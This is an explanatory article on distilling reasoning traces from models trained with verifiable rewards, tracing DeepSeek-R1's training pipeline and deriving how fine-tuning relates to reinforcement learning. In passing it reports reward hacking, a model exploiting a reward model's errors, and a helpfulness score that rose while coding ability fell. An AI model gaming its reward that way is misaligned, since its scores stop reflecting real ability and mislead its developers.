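# Distilling reasoning traces from language models trained on verifiable rewards

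## Answer-checking rewards, reasoning traces and what replacing a reward would mean

Trace distillation teaches a language model, the student, to solve problems by training it to reproduce worked solutions written by another model, the teacher. The teacher usually learned through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems with known answers, a program marked each attempt right or wrong, and training made the right attempts more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the core step in building a reasoning model as either large-scale reinforcement learning or large-scale imitation of outputs from a model already trained that way.

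In the second route, a student can learn to solve competition mathematics without an answer key in its own training program. But the teacher's training used an answer key, and developers often use one again to choose which of the teacher's solutions to keep. Researchers disagree about how much of the student's ability still depends on those earlier checks, partly because they are answering different questions.

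### From a sampled trace to a fine-tuned student

Lambert illustrates the marking with a problem that a schoolchild could do: add up all the prime numbers below 20. The answer is 77.

A language model works on this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A competent model will list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, add them in steps and finish with 77. The text before the final answer is the reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. Because each token is a random draw, a second attempt can go differently. Suppose that four attempts come out like this:

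| Attempt | What the trace does | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the eight primes correctly | 77 | 1 |
| 2 | Leaves out 2 | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | Counts 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 |
| 4 | Leaves out 2 and 7, counts 9 as a prime | 77 | 1 |

The scores come from a verifier, a program that compares each answer with ground truth, meaning information fixed independently of the model that settles whether an answer is right. Here the ground truth is the number 77. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a short script extracts the number and tests whether it equals 77. Attempt 4 earns full marks because the script doesn't check the list of primes. For programming problems, the ground truth is a set of tests that the code must pass, and many different programs may pass them. Lambert, who helped name the method, recalls that it was going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards",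 and adds that verifiable rewards are a slightly wider category, since a checking function can accept solutions that nobody wrote down in advance.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the scores to update the model. In the standard account, summarized in *ReSyn* (2026), the model generates a group of candidate solutions, the verifier scores each one 1 or 0, and an update raises the probability of the rewarded solutions and lowers that of the incorrect ones. After one update on the primes problem, attempts 1 and 4 are a little more likely to recur, and attempts 2 and 3 a little less. The model was not shown a correct solution; it produced attempts 1 and 4 by chance, and the scores identified them as correct.

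This works only when the scores differ. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, they provide no training signal, so many developers train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. They may also go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes one or two passes.

After the teacher is trained, a developer uses rejection sampling, which means sampling several of the teacher's solutions to the primes problem and keeping only those that, like attempts 1 and 4, end in 77. The developer then trains the student on these solutions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce one such teacher, defines the data for this step as pairs containing only a question and a trace. Training raises the probability that the student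 assigns to each next token in the trace, including the final 77.

This last step uses no score. If the developer had included attempt 3 in the file, the same procedure would have pushed the student towards 78 just as strongly. It also pushes the student towards attempt 4's mistake about 9, which the filter did not remove.

### The older hope, turned round

Researchers used imitation in place of rewards long before language models could reason. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system that copied human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a reward. Abbeel and Ng generalised the idea in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that an expert's behaviour maximises an unknown reward. Their algorithm learns from the expert's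 demonstrations and performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward, even if it never identifies the reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique in their title, means extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* puts it. Ng and Russell, two of its founders, valued the reward function more than the behaviour it produces. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them calling it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". On that view, demonstrations are a way to recover the reward when nobody can write it by hand.

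In mathematics, by contrast, developers can easily write a reward but lack good demonstrations. The reward for the primes problem takes one line of code. People write demonstrations slowly, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, argues that human solutions often leave out the steps of reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. So developers use the reward to produce demonstrations, then train models to imitate them.

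The expert in trace distillation is typically a model that got much of its skill from a reward coded by an engineer, whereas Abbeel and Ng's expert could be a human driver who learned without one. When a student model comes close to its teacher, this shows that imitation can pass the skill on, but it leaves open whether anyone could have produced the skill without the reward.

Sun and van der Schaar doubt even that SFT reliably passes on reasoning. They class it as behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, and say that in mathematics it may raise accuracy on familiar types of question but often fails to teach consistent reasoning. They add that long, self-correcting chains of thought are hard to induce through imitation alone. That is plausible for human-written solutions, which seldom contain such chains, but it fits badly with the results developers got once they had traces from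 RLVR-trained models.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a single model as both teacher and student. They started with a 6-billion-parameter model, a set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples of the format. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question, and a filter discarded the rationales that led to wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the rest produced a new model, which attempted the questions again, and the process repeated until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5 per cent, against 73.0 for a model thirty times larger that had been trained to answer directly. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that the filter acts as a reward of 1 or 0, because a discarded rationale contributes nothing to the update. The loop therefore approximates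 reinforcement learning, although each round is plain fine-tuning. They also found that the basic loop stops improving when the model solves no new problems, so they added a step that gives the model the correct answer as a hint.

In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one sampled answer per problem (pass@1), while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw traces, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Developers therefore could not train on the traces, and Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that they were billed for reasoning tokens they could not see. Two months after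 o1's release, *Tülu 3* by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and described the full training method, which used roughly 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its traces visible, together with smaller students fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of which were reasoning examples. In Zhang and colleagues' table, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the same AIME, and R1 scored 79.8. DeepSeek did not release the 800,000 examples, but outsiders could sample new traces from R1, and within months several groups had published datasets of them.

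### Three questions that the debate runs together

Did the R1 students do without the reward? People give opposite answers to this and are sometimes both right, because the question has at least three parts:

1. Did ground-truth checks shape the traces?
2. Does the student's own training call a verifier?
3. Do further gains need new checks?

Answer checks shaped the trace from attempt 1 in two ways. The verifier's scores trained the teacher to write such traces, and the filter compared this one's final answer with 77 before the trace was added to the file. The student that learned from this trace was trained without calling a verifier.

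The third answer depends on which gain one has in mind. If the teacher can also reliably add up the primes below 200, more of its traces will teach the student to do the same, without any new checking. But on a problem the teacher usually gets wrong, most of its traces teach the error, so someone has to separate the good traces from the bad, using an answer key or a substitute for one. Only experiments can show whether a substitute is good enough.

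Small changes to the set-up can change the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other. If the developer drops the filter and trains on everything the teacher model writes, checks have still shaped the traces, because they shaped the teacher. If a person writes the solutions by hand, no verifier has shaped the traces, but the student's training is unchanged. In STaR, every weight update is ordinary imitation, yet each round of the student's own training includes a comparison with the answer key, and the STaR paper reports that the basic loop stops improving without newly solved problems. So someone who reports that "fine-tuning was enough" may be answering the second question, about how the student was trained, while a critic who replies that it was reinforcement learning all along is answering the first, about what shaped the traces.

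Different organisations may also run the checks. For its Open-R1 dataset, the company Hugging Face took 220,000 mathematics problems and sampled two to four traces for each from R1. According to Zhang and colleagues, an answer-matching program verified most of the traces, and another language model judged 12 per cent of the samples. A laboratory that fine-tunes a student on this dataset runs no verifier itself and relies on DeepSeek's checks during the teacher's training and Hugging Face's checks afterwards.

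### Replacing the reward and relocating it

*Replacing the reward* means reaching the same ability without a ground-truth check anywhere in the chain of training that produced it. *Relocating the reward* means removing the check from the student's training but still relying on checks made elsewhere, such as in the teacher's training or the data filter.

By these definitions, a student trained on attempt 1 is a case of relocation, as is any model trained on the Open-R1 traces. A student trained on the schoolteacher's handwritten solution could count as replacement if its earlier training didn't use a verifier either and it ends up as capable as a model trained with RLVR. A student that avoids every verifier but solves half as many problems has gone without the reward but hasn't replaced it.

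Moving the answer-checking out of the student's training has large practical benefits. *DeepSeek-R1* names hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power as the key to drawing reasoning out of a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. Someone training a student on finished traces can skip the verifier and most of the computing. The same traces, checked once, can also be used to train any number of students.

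Replacement is much harder to establish, because the definition covers the whole chain and few developers know all of theirs. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and says it used no synthetic data at that stage. However, it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If any of those models had learned from checked answers, that checking had already slightly influenced R1 before DeepSeek ran its own verifier.

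## Where DeepSeek-R1's pipeline checks answers before distillation

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the 671-billion-parameter base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. It then trained R1 from the same base model in four stages that alternate between imitation and reinforcement learning. Partway through these stages, it collected the roughly 800,000 examples it later used to fine-tune the smaller students.

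DeepSeek's first report on R1, in January 2025, gave few details of the training data. DeepSeek added some in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It published them that September in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of the paper. Outsiders can now tell fairly precisely where DeepSeek used an answer key.

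### R1-Zero and its 5.3 million graded attempts

Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek limited the reasoning problems to those with answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

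R1-Zero's reward combined an accuracy reward, which was the verifier's 1 or 0, with a format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models, which are trained to predict how good an output is, because a model trained for a long time may learn to exploit their mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

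To turn scores into updates, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The software samples a group of attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An attempt's advantage determines how much an update raises or lowers the probability of its tokens. The four attempts at the primes problem earned rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting their mean of 0.5 and dividing by their standard deviation, also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

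The usual alternative to GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model of about the same size to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek argues that this is especially difficult for long reasoning traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO doesn't need the second model. Like earlier methods, it limits how much an attempt can contribute once its probability has shifted, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Information about whether a solution is right comes only from the verifier.

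R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which comes to 512 graded attempts per step and 5,324,800 over the run. It finished before R1's own training started and took 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek reports for the whole project.

Every problem used to train R1-Zero needed a supplied answer or set of tests, and training checked the model's outputs against these 5.3 million times. DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero as learning "without any supervised data" is therefore true only if supervised data means worked solutions, which the model was not given.

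On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6 per cent at the start of training to 77.9 per cent in the revised paper (71.0 in the first version). DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the traces, and they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Students later imitate this self-correcting style, which became much more common while an answer check was the only test of the content.

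The answer check may not be the only source of that style. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had already been trained on a good deal of reasoning text from the web, and suggests that this let it produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. To test whether traces from earlier reasoning models were necessary, DeepSeek ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out the month before OpenAI's o1. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Answer checks can therefore improve a model that was never trained on such traces, but this result from a small model doesn't establish how much such traces contributed to R1-Zero's score of 77.9 per cent.

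### Rewriting R1-Zero's traces for the cold start

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek wanted R1 to be pleasant to use, so it first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of cleaned-up traces, a step it calls the cold start. Lambert puts the set at more than 100,000 examples, but DeepSeek says only "thousands".

R1-Zero generated several traces for each problem, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. For mathematics, a symbolic algebra program compared the answers so that equivalent expressions counted as equal. Other rules removed traces that were repetitive or switched language.

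DeepSeek gathered 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. The sites' original tests were not public, so DeepSeek had an older language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek then checked these tests against solutions that people had already submitted. It discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and from the rest it selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

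A language model wrote these tests, but DeepSeek chose which ones to keep using submissions whose correctness it already knew. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it knew this. It presumably relied on verdicts from Codeforces and AtCoder, in which case some of the checking behind R1 took place when programmers submitted their solutions to those sites.

Much of the other work on the cold-start traces concerned style and readability rather than correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more traces, and people then reviewed the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, tidied the reasoning, translated passages that had slipped into another language and wrote a readable summary of each solution. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning in the first person because users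 find it more engaging, and it warns that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering choices. A student model that writes "Hmm, let me break this down" may have inherited the phrase from the annotators' rewriting, even if it inherited the habit of rechecking from R1-Zero.

According to DeepSeek, the answer check came before V3 rewrote the traces. V3 could therefore have introduced errors into traces that had already passed, though the human reviewers may have caught some of these errors.

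### More graded attempts, with a language reward

DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on the cold-start traces and called the result Dev1. It then trained Dev1 by reinforcement learning, with the same kind of accuracy reward as for R1-Zero, to produce Dev2. It gives no step count for this stage, so 5.3 million is a minimum for the number of attempts graded in producing R1.

DeepSeek also added a reward for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that are in the target language. The total reward was the sum of this and the accuracy reward. When DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, performance stayed about the same on mathematics and fell slightly on coding. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer traces in one language. Dev2's traces therefore reflect a small compromise between accuracy and readability.

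### What went into the 800,000 examples

At or near the end of the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write new traces. It used rejection sampling, generating several traces per problem and keeping only the correct ones.

Until then the pipeline had used only problems that fixed rules could grade. For this set it added others, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses to some of them. V3 received the question, the reference answer and the new response, wrote an analysis and returned "correct" or "incorrect". It didn't need to solve the problem, because it only had to compare the response with the reference. This step therefore still depended on ground truth, but a language model now decided whether a response matched it. V3 was instructed to compare the reasoning as well as the conclusion, which is stricter than comparing final answers alone but possible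 only when the reference includes reasoning. DeepSeek found this kind of judging most effective for short, well-defined answers, and doesn't report how many examples V3 judged.

DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. A correct trace could fail these filters. The final set, with the share of text calculated from DeepSeek's average lengths, looks like this:

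| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The examples DeepSeek classes as non-reasoning cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For certain tasks it had V3 write a chain of thought before answering, but for a simple "hello" it included no reasoning. Human annotators checked the accuracy of the outputs that included reasoning, without comparing them with an answer key.

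The general examples make up 22 per cent of the set but only 6 per cent of its text, because they are short. A student therefore trains mostly on mathematics and code.

The table doesn't quite match DeepSeek's round figures of 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. Mathematics, code, science and logic add up to 626,933 examples, which leaves fewer than 180,000 in the general row. DeepSeek probably counted some software-engineering examples, such as web development, as non-reasoning data in its description but as code in its table. If so, perhaps 20,000 of the code examples, a small part of the whole, never went through the answer filter, and the total of the four reasoning rows is not a count of verified traces.

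Generating traces takes little compute once a model has been trained to produce them. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, a twentieth of what R1-Zero's training took.

### Which model wrote the traces

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two accounts of which model was the students' teacher. When describing the data, it attributes the traces to the model at the end of the first reinforcement learning stage, which would be Dev2. But in the part on distillation, it describes the same 800,000 samples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1".

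The data description is more believable. DeepSeek trained R1 on this set, so the finished R1 cannot have generated it, unless DeepSeek later made a second version of the set without mentioning it. Lambert and a survey of the company's work, *DeepSeek* (2025), also describe the examples as coming from a model still in training. "Generated with DeepSeek-R1" is probably shorthand for the project as a whole.

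The difference between Dev2 and R1 affects how one judges the students. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024. That is much closer to the 74.0 of Dev2, which apparently generated the reasoning traces it was trained on, than to the 79.8 of R1, the model it is named after. The comparison slightly favours the student because it was trained only on Dev2's correct answers. If Dev2 did generate the traces, none of the rewards DeepSeek added later could have shaped them.

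### The stage scores as an experiment

DeepSeek tested a saved copy of the model after each stage. The last two columns show results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems sorted by difficulty. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
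| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on cold-start traces | 59.0 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

Dev1 learned by imitating a few thousand examples, many of them edited R1-Zero traces. This raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0, 19 points below R1-Zero's. Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on code, even though no verifier had scored Dev1's own attempts. The scores don't show why, but the coding traces may have been unusually good, or cleaner formatting may have helped the model turn a sound idea into a working program.

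The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the clearest evidence for what answer checks add. DeepSeek trained Dev1 further with a verifier, and the model's AIME score rose by 15 points. The language reward also changed, but it didn't help with mathematics or code in DeepSeek's separate test.

DeepSeek produced Dev3 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base, rather than Dev2, on the 800,000 examples. It states this in its training settings, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, likewise describes this stage as one that "starts anew". Dev3 therefore inherited none of Dev2's weights and learned from Dev2 only through the traces.

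This makes Dev3 an example of trace distillation where the student is as large as the teacher. DeepSeek trained it entirely by imitation, and it scored 78.1 on AIME, compared with 74.0 for its teacher. The two scored nearly the same on medium coding problems, and Dev3 scored almost three points higher on hard ones. Imitation seems to have kept all of the teacher's measured ability in mathematics and code when the student was large enough.

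The reason Dev3 did better is less clear. DeepSeek had removed Dev2's wrong answers, so Dev3 learned from more accurate answers than Dev2 usually produced. The set also included problems that rules could not grade, which DeepSeek had left out of Dev2's training. The style filters and general examples might have helped or hurt too. DeepSeek doesn't report a version of Dev3 trained on unfiltered traces or one trained without the general data, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. The gain of four percentage points may also be partly luck, since it amounts to little more than one of AIME 2024's 30 problems, although DeepSeek averaged over 64 attempts at each.

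DeepSeek turned Dev3 into R1 with a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. It continued to use rules to grade answers to reasoning problems. For general requests, two reward models trained on ranked responses scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. It had reason to limit them, since in one of its experiments the helpfulness model's score kept rising while the language model got worse at Codeforces problems.

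The whole final stage added 1.7 points on AIME. Its 1,700 steps were the only reinforcement learning applied to R1's own weights, because DeepSeek had restarted from the base model to make Dev3. R1 acquired most of its mathematical ability by imitating an earlier model that had learned from answer checks, so its reputation as a product of reinforcement learning is accurate only in an indirect sense. DeepSeek had therefore already used imitation to pass on what a model learned from answer checks before it trained any of the small students.

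### The students' training run

DeepSeek used six existing Qwen and Llama models as students, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned each one on the 800,000 examples for two or three passes, in batches of 64. This is close to how it trained Dev3, but with a smaller model in place of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Meta had already trained the largest of the six student models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose it because it reasoned slightly better than its predecessor. Any answer checks in Meta's training would therefore have contributed to that student's results, along with DeepSeek's own checks.

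DeepSeek did not follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone, although it expected reinforcement learning to improve the students substantially. At 64 examples per update, one pass through the data takes about 12,600 updates without calling a verifier.

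## What the fine-tuning loss keeps of the reward and what it loses

Each of those 12,600 updates still resembles one that reinforcement learning could have made. Fine-tuning a model on the correct traces among those it wrote itself changes its weights in the same direction as rewarding those traces would. The two kinds of training diverge when a teacher wrote the traces, and the student then misses some of the information in the verifier's rewards.

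### The two objectives side by side

Take a single problem, and let y stand for a complete trace with its final answer. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces y, and R(y) for the verifier's score, 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected reward:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The sum runs over every trace the model could write, so J is simply the model's pass@1 on this problem. SFT minimizes a loss computed from a file of traces:

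L = −(average of log π(y) over the traces in the file)

Because π(y) is a product of token probabilities, log π(y) is a sum with one term per token. The reward R does not appear in the loss L.

To raise J, training follows its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases J fastest. The scores don't depend on the weights, so only π(y) changes. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient is:

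∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The factor π(y) lets a developer estimate this sum by sampling traces from the model and multiplying each one's ∇log π(y) by its score. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, build on this estimator, which dates from 1992 and goes by the name REINFORCE. With a reward of 1 or 0 the wrong traces drop out, leaving:

∇J = p × (average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own correct traces)

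Here p is the model's pass rate. The average is the direction SFT would follow if trained on those correct traces. SFT on filtered traces is therefore a form of reward-weighted imitation, with weight 1 for correct traces and 0 for wrong ones.

Suppose a model has three possible traces for a problem. It writes a wrong one with probability 0.6, a long correct one with probability 0.3 and a short correct one with probability 0.1. Filtering removes the wrong trace and leaves the other two in shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If the model has a separate logit for each trace, SFT changes each logit in proportion to the trace's share of the filtered data minus its current probability, which gives −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15. The policy gradient gives −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, which are the SFT changes multiplied by the pass rate of 0.4. Both methods make the wrong trace less likely, because the probabilities have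 to add up to 1.

The factor p matters when training covers many problems. Plain reinforcement learning gives little weight to a problem the model rarely solves, while SFT on one trace per problem weights all problems equally. GRPO falls in between because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives hard problems more weight than plain reinforcement learning does.

The match also lasts for only one update, because reinforcement learning then samples new attempts from the updated model. STaR only approximates reinforcement learning because it samples new rationales just once per round.

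### When a fixed teacher writes the traces

A student trained on a file of the teacher's traces never replaces them with its own. The loss has the same form as it would on the student's own samples, but it pulls the student towards the teacher's mix of correct traces, even though any other mix of correct traces would give the same expected reward.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, express this by asking what reward would make a policy gradient equal to the SFT update. For a problem with one trace in the file, the answer is:

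implied reward of y = (1 if y is the trace in the file, otherwise 0) ÷ π(y)

Unlike the verifier's reward, the reward implied by the fine-tuning loss is zero for a correct solution that isn't in the file. For example, a student might add the primes below 20 in pairs, as 3 + 17, 7 + 13, 11 + 19 and 2 + 5, and reach 77. The verifier would give this full marks, but the implied reward is zero if the file contains only the teacher's left-to-right sum.

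Dividing by π(y) also gives a very large implied reward to a trace the student would hardly ever write. This is much of the appeal of distillation. If a student would find a certain solution once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning could take a very long time to reward it, but SFT starts teaching it immediately. The drawback is that the same large weight applies to the teacher's turns of phrase.

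*On the Generalization of SFT* treats the division as a flaw and proposes dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies the loss on each token by the student's probability for that token. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 examples each in mathematics and medicine. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 12.6 per cent before training, 16.7 after ordinary SFT and 27.8 after dynamic fine-tuning. In medicine, a Llama model of the same size averaged 31.4 per cent before training, 33.4 after SFT and only 29.2 after dynamic fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the dynamic fine-tuning averages to 28.8 in mathematics and 42.0 in medicine.

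Ignoring unlikely tokens may help when a model already has most of the skill and hurt when it has to learn facts to which it assigns low probability. However, the experiments in the two fields used different models, which might explain some of the difference.

### Qin and Springenberg's lower bound

Even with a fixed teacher, lowering the SFT loss raises a lower bound on the expected reward J. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show this in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* by adapting an older result from reinforcement learning.

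Write μ(y) for the probability that the teacher produces y, and assume the teacher has some chance of writing anything the student could write. The student's expected reward is then an average over the teacher's traces, with each trace reweighted:

J = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) ÷ μ(y)] × R(y)

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, and the two sides are equal only when x = 1. Applying this to the ratio in brackets gives:

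J ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) [1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)]

Only log π(y) depends on the student. Collecting everything else into a constant C, and writing p for the teacher's pass rate, gives:

J ≥ C − p × L

L is the SFT loss on the teacher's correct traces. Qin and Springenberg omit C from the bound in their main text but include it in the appendix. Without C, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the inequality would hold for every student, however bad, because a pass rate can't be negative.

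Qin and Springenberg point out that the bound gets looser as the student moves away from the teacher. The three-trace model shows this. If it is the teacher and the student starts as an identical copy, the student's pass rate and the bound are both 0.4. After the student learns the filtered shares of 0.75 and 0.25, its pass rate is 1, but the bound rises only to 0.77.

They also give an example in which SFT learns a suboptimal policy. Pulling a left-hand lever wins half the time, and pulling a right-hand lever always wins. A demonstrator chooses at random, and a filter keeps only the wins, so two-thirds of the remaining examples are right-hand pulls. A student that imitates them wins five times in six. Reinforcement learning would learn to pull the right-hand lever every time.

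A finished trace isn't a gamble like this, because the verifier always gives the same text the same score, but choosing how to begin one can be. If half of the teacher's attempts to list the primes from memory end in the wrong answer, the filter keeps only the successful half, and the student learns to list primes from memory without any sign that it is risky. This wouldn't matter if the student could copy the successful continuations perfectly, but a weaker student will make mistakes of its own.

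As a remedy, Qin and Springenberg weight each example by the probability that a slightly older copy of the student would write it, divided by the teacher's probability of writing it. In the lever problem, this restores the best policy because it uses how often the teacher chose each lever before filtering. The teacher pulled the left lever half the time, but only a third of the surviving examples are pulls of the left lever, so that lever must fail more often.

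They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces. It scored 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7 per cent for ordinary SFT on the same traces, a difference of three problems out of 30. They say the teacher was a Google Gemini model whose parameters they didn't have, so they used the student's starting model in its place, and the method's weights therefore measured how far the student had moved from it. The gain may be real, but it isn't evidence that the method recovered anything about the teacher's failures.

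### The reward inside an ideal teacher

The lower bound takes the teacher as given. If the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, its probabilities contain the reward, at least in an idealized case.

Many developers train with a penalty for leaving the starting model, which is called π₀ here. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) over the traces the trained model writes. The objective for one problem is then:

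expected reward − β × KL(π from π₀)

To find the best possible π, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

The distribution π* gives each trace its original probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β) and divided by Z, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π from π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal teacher is π = π*.

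Taking logarithms recovers the reward:

R(y) = β × log(π*(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every trace on a given problem, so the log-ratio of teacher to starting model encodes the reward up to one unknown constant per problem. The objective of direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, compares the same scaled log-ratios for the two answers.

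With β = 0.5, a correct trace's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.4, before rescaling. The three traces come out like this:

| Trace | Reward | Starting model | Ideal teacher | After filtering | Teacher ÷ start | β × log of that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.63 |
| Long, correct | 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 2.08 | 0.37 |
| Short, correct | 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 2.08 | 0.37 |

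In the last column, the entries for a correct trace and the wrong one differ by exactly 1, the difference in their rewards. The two correct traces have equal entries because the verifier gave them the same reward.

The long correct trace is three times as common as the short one in the starting model's output, and the ratio is the same in the teacher's output and the filtered file. The answer check does not change it. A trace like attempt 4 at the primes problem, which reached 77 with a wrong list, would likewise be as common relative to sound solutions in the teacher's output as in the starting model's.

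It also follows that filtering the ideal teacher's traces gives the same file as filtering the starting model's. Using the teacher only reduces sampling, from 2.5 attempts per correct trace to about 1.2. Real reinforcement learning seems to do more, because a habit such as rechecking, once rewarded on one problem, can spread to others. The formula leaves this out because it treats each problem separately.

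### Reading fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) shows that minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence of the student from the expert, averaged over the expert's traces. This divergence becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the expert writes, so the student learns to cover all the traces in the training data, both short and long.

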